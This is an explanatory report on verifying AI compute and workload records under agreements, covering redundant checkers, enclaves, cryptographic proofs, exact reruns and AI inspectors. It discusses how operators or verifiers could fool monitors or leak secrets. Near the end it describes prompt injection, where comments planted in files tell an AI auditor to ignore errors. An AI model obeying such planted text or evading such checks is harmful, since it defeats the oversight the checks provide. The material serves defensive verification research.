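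That argument assumes that the expected answer cannot reach the processor another way. The operator supplies most of the inputs, including prompts that may contain any text. It could hide a code in a prompt that triggers a sabotaged chip to produce the false answer. The Russian experts' radioactive label would have worked in much the same way. The verifier could make this harder by rerunning some jobs on chips from several manufacturers, since the operator would then have to sabotage all of them.

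The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's work before any output leaves. The sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware design code, which is short enough that engineers could plausibly prove it correct. But TrustGuard relied on a single sentry that everyone trusted, whereas Cankaya's version would need three checkers, each with a different owner.

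### What if the machines share a flaw?

Comparing results exposes a fault only if at least one machine lacks it. Cankaya therefore wants the three machines to use independently sourced parts and to share as little code as possible.

An operator that wants to get a forbidden job past the check has to fool only the verifier's machine and the third party's, because it controls its own. If an attack had a 1% chance of fooling each of them, and the two chances were independent, it would succeed one time in 10,000. But if both machines used the same faulty software to unpack the records, an attack that fooled one would also fool the other, so it would succeed one time in 100. The same reasoning applies to a verifier that wants to smuggle out secrets, except that it has to fool the operator's machine and the third party's.

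Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise attacking it in secret until an attack worked reliably. If all the machines shared a flaw, the state might well find it within a few years, so real differences between the machines matter more than how many there are.

The third machine also helps only if its owner is independent. If the third party secretly worked with the operator, the verifier's only protection would be its own machine. This would still be better than having to trust a machine the operator had built.

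Some flaws would be difficult to keep out:

- **Fast chips.** All three owners might buy AI chips from the same company because few others make good ones. A sabotaged chip could then give the same false answer three times, and the checkers would not notice.
- **Test software.** The two sides might agree on one program to decide whether an answer breaks the rules. If that program has a loophole, three perfect machines will all miss the same violation.
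- **Arithmetic.** Different chips may round numbers differently, so machines that differ more may also disagree more often. Engineers might be tempted to make them more alike, which would increase the risk of a shared flaw.

The second problem is probably the hardest to avoid. Each side could write its own test program from the same written rules, but the programs might disagree about borderline cases.

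Earlier research supports the general idea more than this particular use of it. Cankaya cites *N-Variant Systems*, which describes running different versions of a program and holding back the output until they agree. An attacker must then find one input that defeats every version at once. Another project, SAFER PATH, aimed to protect against sabotaged hardware by using physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip. Aircraft and railways also compare the results of several computers, mostly to catch accidental failures. Nobody has yet built the three-machine system and let skilled attackers try to break it.

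The comparison also does not stop a machine from leaking data by radio or through its power cable. In the main data centre, a very slow leak might be tolerable, because most useful results of AI work are too large to send that way. The analysis room needs much stricter shielding, because the verifier's own programmable machine handles weights and customer data there, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

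Cankaya lists several unanswered practical questions, including how to power the machines without creating a way for data to leave and how to install each side's equipment safely. The two sides also have to decide how to build the device that sends in data before the splitters copy it, since all three machines depend on it.

### On site or at a shared facility

Cankaya prefers an analysis room inside every monitored data centre. Baker and colleagues discuss on-site and off-site chips, but intend the trusted cluster mainly for a separate site. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose a "mutually trusted data center", which might be a new building in a neutral country.

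The main advantage of the on-site option is that confidential data never leaves the operator's premises. With a shared facility, a spy could copy the encrypted data on its way there and keep it until someone found a way to decrypt it. Some operators may refuse to take that risk with model weights that cost billions of dollars to develop.

An on-site room could also be small. Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough, whereas a data centre with 200,000 chips has thousands of racks. Guards could protect three racks far more strictly than the whole building.

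However, an operator with 20 data centres would need 20 such rooms and 60 machines. Secrets could leak from each room, and each would need shielding, guards and regular inspections. The verifier would also have to protect its machines inside a building that the operator controls. Cankaya suggests cameras, sensors and guards from diverse backgrounds, but a cheating operator would still have more opportunities to tamper than at a neutral site.

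With one or two shared facilities, the two sides could afford thicker walls, more guards and more thorough chip inspections. They could also keep the machines busier. If 3,200 random challenges are enough to catch widespread cheating, each of 20 data centres would handle only 160, so machines at every site might often stand idle. A shared facility could process all 3,200. Sharing would save less on computing if the verifier wanted the same confidence about each data centre separately, because each would then need 3,200 challenges.

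A successful attack on a shared facility could expose many operators' secrets at once. The two sides would also need a secure way to move the data, and they would have to trust the host country not to interfere. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take one to five years before a verifier could rerun samples of AI jobs this way. Constructing the building would take part of that time, but they expected securing its hardware to be harder.

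Rival states would probably find the on-site option easier to accept, because neither would have to send its most valuable models abroad. The extra rooms would cost little compared with the data centres around them. A shared facility seems better suited to a national regulator that checks many smaller companies, since each may have too few chips to justify its own guarded room. Cankaya leaves the choice open, because it depends on what the authorities responsible for each side's secrets would consider safe enough.

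## Confidential chips and cryptographic proofs as alternatives

The analysis computer needs a guarded room because someone with physical access to an ordinary computer can find ways to read its memory. Some commercial chips have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave, that is meant to hide data even from the computer's owner. If enclaves worked perfectly, one chip could replace the guards, the shielding and the duplicate machines. Cryptographic methods rely on mathematics instead of special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove a statement about a record without revealing the record. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute on data that none of them sees in full.

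### How a protected chip would check a record

The operator and the verifier would first agree on a program that matches challenged records to their hashes, runs the tests and prints "pass" or "fail". Each would read the source code, build the program on its own computer and hash the result. If the build process is deterministic, the two hashes will match.

The operator loads the program onto the protected chip. The chip hashes each layer of software as it starts and signs the hashes with a secret key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that the key comes from secret numbers the manufacturer put into the chip, and that the manufacturer publishes certificates showing which keys belong to genuine chips. The verifier sends a new random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so the operator cannot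 reuse an old one.

If the hashes match the expected values, the operator encrypts the records so that only the program inside the enclave can read them. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so a technician who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The program runs the tests and releases a signed verdict. The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

An attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is safe. For example, if the agreed software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the software. Trask and colleagues therefore use an operating system without remote login, keyboard or screen. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) adds that the hash must cover the program's settings as well as its code, because otherwise someone might turn off half the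 tests without changing the hash.

The operator may also want to hide some of the code, because rerunning a job requires the operator's software for running the model, which can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive lines and restricting them to an approved list of functions, which includes ordinary arithmetic but nothing that sends data out. This prevents leaks but not necessarily false results, because the hidden lines could use permitted arithmetic to produce a stored answer without running the model.

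### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The demonstration used public data in place of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The enclave used an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

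Each side first provided made-up data in the same format as its real data. A researcher could use the made-up data to write the test, and both organisations approved the code before the real data went into the enclave. The enclave hid the biology questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute, but the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) remained visible. Only the researcher who started the test received the result.

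The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

A test with real secrets on both sides followed two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

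The AVERI test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, that outsiders could not exactly rebuild the operating system, and that a Google service checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it still had to place some trust in the company whose model it was testing.

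Analysing workload records would require more than the pilot did. AVERI received the model's full answers and graded them itself, whereas an operator would want only a short verdict to leave the chip. The program would also have to match every input to a hash from the network tap. The largest models need many chips, so the enclaves would have to work together, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

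More trials are likely, as the US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that involve sensitive data. But in January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues defined four levels of assurance for AI audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* and judged that the top two were not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### Trusting the manufacturer and the chip's holder

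The main objection to enclaves is that both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z notes that anyone who controls the keys for certifying chips could produce a valid attestation for any program, without having the chip. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds unless the manufacturer and the company running the computer work together against the user.

That is a reasonable assumption for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company, but much less so between China and the United States, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American and the US government might pressure them.

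The operator would also have physical control of the chip. Gloria Z disagrees with the claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats from Vaultody, a firm that safeguards digital assets. Manufacturers originally designed enclaves to resist hostile software and the administrators who control it, and a state with the chip in its own building could do much more. Researchers have found numerous weaknesses in commercial enclaves, some of which exposed protected data or secret keys.

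Defenders of enclaves reply that complex systems always have bugs and that finding them makes enclaves safer. Manufacturers can fix many of these bugs, and an attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so a verifier can reject a chip that lacks the latest fixes. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on enclaves, which gives the industry a commercial reason to improve enclaves. Projects such as OpenTitan publish security chip designs so that outsiders can inspect them.

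This reply is more convincing for accidental flaws than for deliberate ones. A later fix cannot recover weights that someone has already copied, and publishing a design does not prevent the manufacturer from misusing its keys. Gloria Z thinks most of the security problems can be fixed but considers the keys the biggest open question. In the meantime, rival states could use protected chips inside a guarded room, where a thief would have to get past both the guards and the chip's protections.

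Some people hope to go further and monitor a whole data centre by having every chip attest to what it runs, but an attestation covers only one enclave, and the same machine could start a second one for forbidden work. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 calculations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hidden enclaves matter less for an analysis computer, which only has to correctly process the records it receives.

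The protection on confidential chips slows them only a little. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests in which a protected H100 produced 2.9% less output when it handled 64 requests at once and 15.4% less when it handled one at a time.

### Proving a statement without showing the record

You can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without revealing which one is red. Your friend holds one in each hand, hides them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You look again and say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince your friend that the balls differ.

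An AI operator would prove a statement such as "the model with this hash, given the prompt with this hash, produced the answer with this hash". The operator's computer would break the calculation into simple steps and record the difference between the claimed result and the correct one for each step, so a correct calculation would give a list of zeros.

Reading the whole list would take the verifier a long time and could reveal secrets. Instead, the operator commits to the list, and the verifier treats its entries as the coefficients of a polynomial:

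E(x) = e₀ + e₁x + e₂x² + … + e_d x^d

The verifier then asks for the value of E at a random x. If every entry is zero, the answer is always zero, but if any entry is not, E(x) can be zero for at most *d* values of x. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that picks such random values from about 2^124 possibilities. With a million entries, a false list would pass with a probability of about 1 in 2^104.

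Real systems use more elaborate versions of this idea. They also add random numbers to mask the values the verifier sees. They usually compute x from a hash so that the operator can send the proof as a single file.

To rely on a cryptographic proof, the verifier has to trust the mathematics, the proof software and its own computer, but it does not have to trust the operator's chips or enter the operator's building. Song points out that such a proof shows only that the operator has a correct calculation, not which chips carried it out. It therefore cannot replace the network tap or the search for undeclared work.

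### How fast the proofs are

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove one 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 2.6 tokens per second.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that cryptographic proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November, has the best 2026 speed for a model with hidden weights. According to Solberg, it processed 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds on one H100, or about 110 tokens per second. Its model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Adjusted for the number of parameters used per token, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer chip. By default, though, each proof confirms only the single token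 that follows the text.

Sable covers whole replies. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the model, so Sable is not a zero-knowledge system. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights.

According to Song, FlashProve still needs 71 to 93 times as much computing as processing the same text normally. Few companies would accept that for every answer, but a verifier would need proofs only for the records it challenged. At the 200,000-chip site in Cankaya's example, 3,200 proofs a day would add about 0.002% to the computing, even if each proof took 93 times as much as the original work. The extra computing is therefore not the main obstacle to proving a random sample of answers.

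Faster checks reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the operator commits to all of a calculation's intermediate values, and the verifier examines only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the verifier sees the weights on the path, so a company with a secret model would reveal a small part of it in each check.

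### What the proofs can cover

A larger obstacle is that most proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the computations of a whole-number copy of the model. The most likely next token from Solberg's copy of a 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's 86.3% of the time. In a 100-token answer, the two would differ on about 14 tokens, so a proof about the copy could not confirm the original's exact output.

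The operator could solve this by serving the whole-number version to its customers, and Solberg has built software that does so. But that version is somewhat less accurate, and the operator would have to switch to it before the tap recorded any traffic.

Song instead checks random parts of the original calculation and allows for rounding. With the default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computing, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. Song's test of a complete reply with the default limits used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

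Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered a challenge of 512 tokens. Large training runs process trillions of tokens, so a verifier could probably check only small samples of such a run.

The two sides also have to express each test as an exact calculation. An operator could prove that an agreed classifier had labelled a conversation "permitted", since the classifier is itself a model. The results of an open-ended investigation would be much harder to prove, because each question might depend on the answer to the last.

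### Computing on data that nobody sees whole

Secure multi-party computation can be useful when the verifier also has secret data, such as a list of dangerous biological sequences. It usually splits each secret number into random pieces.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much computing two companies used in total, but neither wants to reveal its own figure. Company A used 70 units and company B used 50. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum.

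- A splits 70 into 380 and 690, which add up to 1,070. It keeps 380 and gives 690 to B.
- B splits 50 into 905 and 145, which add up to 1,050. It keeps 145 and gives 905 to A.
- A adds its two pieces and gets 285. B adds its two pieces and gets 835.
- The regulator adds 285 and 835 and gets 120, the correct total.

Each company has seen only a random piece of the other's number, and the regulator has learned only the total.

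Companies can add hidden numbers without exchanging messages, but they generally have to exchange messages to multiply them. A model with 13 billion parameters needs roughly 13 billion multiplications for every token. The companies can send many of these messages together, but the traffic still makes the method slow for large models. It works better for totals, comparisons and searches for items on a list. The companies could also enter false numbers, so the calculation would have to check them against hashes from the taps.

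An enclave can do the same job faster. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both could inspect a short program, send their bank balances to the enclave that runs it, and receive only the answer. But they would again have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

The table compares these methods with the guarded machines from the previous section.

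| Method | Whom each side must trust | Cost | Readiness | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded machines | Its own machine and guards | Secure rooms, staff and several sets of machines | Nobody has built a full version for AI | Almost any agreed program |
| Protected chip | The manufacturer, whoever holds the chip, and the agreed software | About 3% to 15% of an H100's output | On sale and tested on a small commercial model, but doubtful between rival states | Almost any agreed program that fits on the protected chips |
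| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | About 71 to 93 times normal computing for FlashProve | Prototypes, mostly for whole-number copies of models | Exact calculations, such as whether a model produced an answer |
| Multi-party computation | The mathematics, the software, and at least one party that does not pool its pieces with the others | Heavy network traffic | Usable for small calculations, slow for large models | Totals, comparisons and list searches |

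## Which tests may be run on the records

A guarded machine or a protected chip can run almost any program, including one that searches a company's records for trade secrets. The operator and the verifier therefore have to agree on each test before it runs.

### How a test gets permission to run

Suppose a treaty bans covert influence campaigns, and the verifier writes a program to look for them in chatbot conversations. The operator's engineers read the source code to check that the program opens only the records it needs and can output only the agreed verdict. Both sides then compare hashes of the program, as they would for a protected chip, and sign it so that the checkers in Cankaya's design will run it. Any new version has a different hash and must be approved again.

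But the same code can serve several purposes. A program that searches for influence campaigns could also search for the names of a rival's customers. To prevent this, the two sides would have to sign the search terms as well as the code, and state which rule the test is for, which records it may read and when permission runs out. If an AI model examines the records, they would also have to sign its weights and written instructions.

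Work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) has considered how to control later changes. A FlexHEG would put a small processor in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip to check how people use the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the power to set a FlexHEG's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that a FlexHEG accept an update only if enough of the parties named beforehand have approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers.

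A FlexHEG could also block the chip unless an update arrived every three months, say, which would give the operator a reason to reach agreement. If permission for a test on an analysis computer expired, however, only the checking would stop, so an operator with something to hide would have a reason to delay. An agreement could avoid this by keeping the old version of a test in force until both sides approve a new one.

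### Should the operator know the tests?

An operator can inspect an open test for hidden leaks, but it can also practise passing it. With a copy of the program that detects influence campaigns, it could reword its forbidden prompts until they passed. A secret test is harder to prepare for, but the operator would have to let an unknown program read its most valuable data. A supposed test for weapons research could instead leak the first bit of a secret key by reporting "fail" whenever that bit was 1.

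One compromise is to publish the program and hide only some of its inputs. In Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot, the evaluators kept their prompts secret from the company. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes something similar for an AI auditor that reads private files. Everyone can inspect the auditor's code, but the verifier sends it questions directly, and the operator sees them only in a report at the end. Rowstron notes that the operator could instead approve each question first. That would give the operator more control, but also advance warning.

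Learning what a test checks is of little use to an operator that can no longer change its records. The verifier could write a test in secret and give the operator only its hash. Once the network tap had fixed that month's records, the verifier would reveal the code, and the operator would inspect it before it ran. However, an operator that realised it would fail could reject the code on a pretext, so someone else would need the power to overrule it. The verifier would also have to keep writing new tests, because the operator could prepare for each one after its first use.

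### Running a declared job again

Before judging whether a job broke the rules, the analysis computer has to establish that the job ran as declared. For a chatbot answer, it would:

1. Load the declared model and check its weights against their hash.
2. Load the recorded prompt and settings, including the "seed" that determines the random choices the model made.
3. Compute the answer again.
4. Compare the new answer with the recorded one.

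If the operator had secretly used a different model, the answers would normally differ, but they can also differ when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choices turned off and got 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

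To save time, AI chips add up huge quantities of numbers in groups. The grouping depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is processing together. Different groupings can give slightly different totals. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

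Even a perfect match shows only that the declared job gives the recorded result. A forbidden job would also match if the operator declared it accurately, so another test has to examine the job's content. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that an operator has designed to fool a verifier who repeats only parts of a job.

### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of these differences only look random. Cankaya ran a range of models repeatedly on unmodified software and got results identical to the last bit as long as the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. Two A100 chips from different cloud companies gave the same results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their content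 never did.

The exception was software that lets different parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in some routines for unpacking compressed weights. Switching to a different unpacking routine made the results repeatable for one model, Qwen 3 8B.

To make an exact rerun possible, the operator would have to record five things besides the prompt and the random settings:

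- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the operator used
- how it divided the model between chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so recording it adds one number per step.

The verifier may not have the same type of chip as the operator, so Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test, the program ran part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a 4,000-token text and matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared.

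Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day this way would take at least 30 server processors, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The estimate assumes 6,000 tokens per request, including the prompt. The computing overhead appears much lower than the 10,000-fold figure an expert gave Baker and colleagues for imitating a chip, probably because Cankaya's program imitates only the rounding.

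The 3,200 answers in the estimate come from only 50 batches of 64. If the operator falsified whole batches, checking 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of catching a 0.1% rate of cheating, instead of 96%. The verifier should therefore choose answers from different batches.

Exact matching would leave an operator almost no room to hide messages in small deviations from the expected answer. It could also expose hidden work. Suppose an operator declares that a chip was processing eight requests together when it was processing twelve. The four extra requests can change the rounding of the other eight, and then the rerun won't match.

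This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes give identical results. When Cankaya tested how models read prompts, the batch size stopped making a difference above about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has written software for its V4 models that gives the same results at any batch size. That makes reruns easier but removes the evidence of extra requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

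The program that imitates rounding also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya expects that it can be extended to them without new kinds of arithmetic, and several such models gave identical results when rerun on real chips. The tests covered only Nvidia chips running finished models to answer prompts. Training is harder to reproduce because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can avoid this by choosing slower or more carefully designed routines.

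### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues accept that reruns will differ slightly and try to measure whether the differences are too large. To generate each token, a model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier uses the same seed as the operator, it gets the same random numbers, and more than 98% of its tokens match the operator's.

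When a token in the operator's answer does not match the verifier's top choice, the verifier measures the gap between the two tokens' totals. Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.31 for "contract" and 9.30 for "agreement", but the operator's answer contains "agreement". The gap of 0.01 could easily be a rounding difference, whereas a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

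In a second version, the operator also stores a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, which reveals changes to the calculation even when the chosen tokens match. The fingerprint cannot show whether the operator chose the tokens honestly, so it does not replace the first version.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each setup. The table shows roughly how many tokens they needed to detect a change in the 8-billion-parameter models.

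| What the operator changed | Using the answers alone | Using fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run | 100 to 500 tokens | 1 to 4 tokens |
| Stored the model's working notes on the text in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | About 4 tokens (one model) |
| Used a different random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | Does not apply |

The answers-only method was weaker for the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest comparison runs came from several types of equipment. In that case, it could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness, or a fault that made the software choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. It worked well when the verifier used the same equipment as the operator. With mixed equipment, giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped.

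The method relies on averages, so it is better at detecting an operator that always uses a cheaper model than one that occasionally alters an answer. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary for commercial services, which use many kinds of chips and software. Exact matching seems more realistic under a treaty, which could require operators to record the details that Cankaya lists, at least for answers from finished models.

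### Fixed programs and human auditors

A simple program is enough to check some rules. For example, it can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing the model's hash with the hashes on the list. Both sides can inspect such a program, and it gives the same result every time.

Scher and Thiergart propose a program that compares readings of a chip's activity with approved patterns, such as that of a particular model answering prompts on 128 H100 chips. They are unsure how much the patterns would vary in practice. A similar program in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy in tests. But such readings do not reveal the content of the model's answers.

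Fixed programs are less reliable for tests that depend on meaning. A filter that looks for certain words will miss an influence campaign that avoids them, and may flag a journalist writing about such a campaign.

People are better at such judgements. Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors to read the code when chip activity matches no approved pattern. If a model produced similar readings on harmless and secret data, the inspectors might need to see only the job that used harmless data. They could work in a supervised reading room, undergo the same searches as at the trusted cluster, and take out only a verdict.

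Guards cannot make an auditor forget what they have read, though, so an engineer who spends a day reading a rival's training code may leave with valuable ideas. Petrie and Aarne discuss options for FlexHEGs that range from basic auditing to sophisticated automated checks. They want automated checks because these are fast and do not require showing auditors the details of a model.

People also read slowly. A request of 6,000 tokens is about 4,500 words and takes roughly 18 minutes to read, so reading 3,200 such requests would take 120 people a full working day. Human auditors are therefore more useful for new kinds of software and for the few records that other tests have flagged.

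### AI inspectors

An AI inspector can read the records for meaning faster than any human team could, and engineers can wipe its memory afterwards. Cankaya wants to use AI inspectors to answer questions such as what people used a model for or what kind of data it was trained on.

Anthropic already does a related kind of analysis with Clio, a system that analyses how customers use its Claude models and shows staff only high-level summaries. According to Cankaya, Clio has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not let its results trigger automatic penalties.

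Hausenloy and Li built a tool that gives Claude a record of a chip's power use, activity, memory, clock speed and temperature. Claude uses the record to judge whether the chip was training or running a model, and how large the model was. It also reports how confident it is and which readings it relied on. Cankaya describes the demonstration but gives no accuracy figure.

Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing, which has been tested in more detail, examines files instead of hardware readings. The verifier uses one AI model to break a broad question into simple ones. A second model, the auditor, answers them by listing, searching and reading the operator's files. A filter blocks any reply other than True, False, Unsure or Error. The operator limits the number of questions per session, for instance to 40, and the number of file requests the auditor can make for each question.

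The auditor is meant to run in a protected enclave and keeps no memory between sessions. The operator hashes every file at the start, so it cannot swap one halfway through. The operator's software and the auditor sign a running record of every file request and reply.

Rowstron tested the system on public code from 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Two of the five questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. The other three were about the quality of the code. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

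On the first two questions, the system answered "yes" 37 times out of 42, and Rowstron thought the five exceptions were justified. Rowstron then paired each set of code with the wrong paper, and the system correctly answered "no" all 42 times. It also detected that the code for Agentic Witnessing itself lacked the question limits that a draft of the paper described.

The answers about quality were less reliable. They should not have depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. Rowstron gives a figure below 20%, which appears to be a share of all 105 answers, including the 42 about whether the paper and code matched. Many of the changes seem to have involved borderline cases.

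Rowstron also asked Gemini CLI, a Google programming tool with full access to the code, to review the original answers. It disagreed with 11 of the 105, all of them about quality. In one case, Agentic Witnessing had called a codebase complete even though, according to Gemini CLI, its source files were empty. The check was not fully independent, because both systems used Google's Gemini models and Gemini CLI had access to the earlier answers. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

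For the test, Rowstron simulated an enclave on an ordinary computer, and the auditor sent the contents of files to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. An operator with secret records would want the model to run inside the analysis computer. Rowstron describes a version that does this with a smaller model, but did not test it on the 21 papers.

An operator could also plant instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this attack, known as prompt injection. The signed record would preserve evidence of it, which might deter operators. This deterrent is weaker when the records contain chatbot conversations, because any customer can type such an instruction. An operator could pose as a customer, type one and deny responsibility.

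AI inspectors would also make it harder to compare verdicts from three machines, because different models would often give different verdicts on borderline cases and copies of one model would make the same mistakes.

For these reasons, an AI inspector may work best as a filter that picks out suspicious conversations for a fixed program or a human auditor to examine. But the filter would have to be accurate, because an error rate of 1% would wrongly flag 32 of every 3,200 honest records.

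### Testing old records again

The prospect of better tests helps to deter cheating. But to let the verifier rerun old jobs exactly, the operator would need to store the old weights, software and batch sizes as well as the conversations. If the old chips were no longer available, a program that reproduces their rounding would help.

Testing old records again also makes it easy to use them for new purposes. Suppose a customer discusses politics and money with a chatbot in 2027, when the only approved test is for influence campaigns run by governments. In 2030, a government might want to search the same conversations for tax fraud or for supporters of the opposition. It would only have to change the program, since the records and the machine would already be there.

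Requiring fresh consent gives customers limited protection, because the operator and the verifier sign the new test but the customer does not. Two governments that distrust each other might still agree to search their own citizens' conversations. An agreement could require another signature, perhaps from a data protection authority, but those who control updates might be able to remove that requirement later. Petrie and Aarne note that an update to a FlexHEG could change the rules for approving future updates.

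Requiring fresh consent for each new test can also weaken the deterrent, because an operator could veto the test that would expose it. The operator could instead agree in advance to better tests for existing rules, with a neutral party confirming that each new test serves the same purpose as the old one. A test for a new rule would apply only to records made after that rule took effect. The neutral party would still face hard cases. For example, a new AI inspector with the same instructions might apply the term "influence campaign" much more broadly than the old one did.

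## How much information may leave the analysis computer

After approving a test, the two sides still have to agree on an output limit, which is how much of the result the verifier will see. Under the strictest limit, the analysis computer releases only "pass" or "fail". Under looser limits, it could also name the suspicious records, print a short report, or let an auditor take away the numbers a model computed while writing an answer. A fuller result makes a problem easier to understand, but it can also let a dishonest verifier smuggle out more secrets.

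### Counting the possible messages

Engineers measure the amount of information a message can carry in bits. If the computer can choose between N different messages, each message carries at most log₂ N bits. The limit is one bit for two possible messages, two bits for four, and about ten bits for 1,000. The length of the message does not change this limit. "Pass" has four letters, but it carries at most one bit if the only alternative is "fail".

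The same applies to hashes. In Cankaya's design, the computer can name the hashes of suspicious records when it finds a violation. A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long, but the verifier already has the hashes of all the records it challenged, so naming one out of 1,000 reveals only about ten bits of information. The operator has to check that each named hash is on the list of challenged records. Otherwise the computer could send a stolen 256-bit encryption key, which would look just like a hash.

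The table assumes that the verifier challenges 1,000 records a day. It shows the most information each kind of release could carry, and how long a thief using all of that capacity would need to steal a 256-bit key or a one-terabyte model.

| Released each day | Most it can carry | Time to steal the key | Time to steal the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on all 1,000 records | 1 bit | 256 days | 22 billion years |
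| A verdict with the hashes of up to ten suspicious records, in a fixed order | 78 bits | 4 days | 280 million years |
| A separate verdict on each record | 1,000 bits | About 6 hours | 22 million years |
| A one-page report of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | One report | About 900,000 years |
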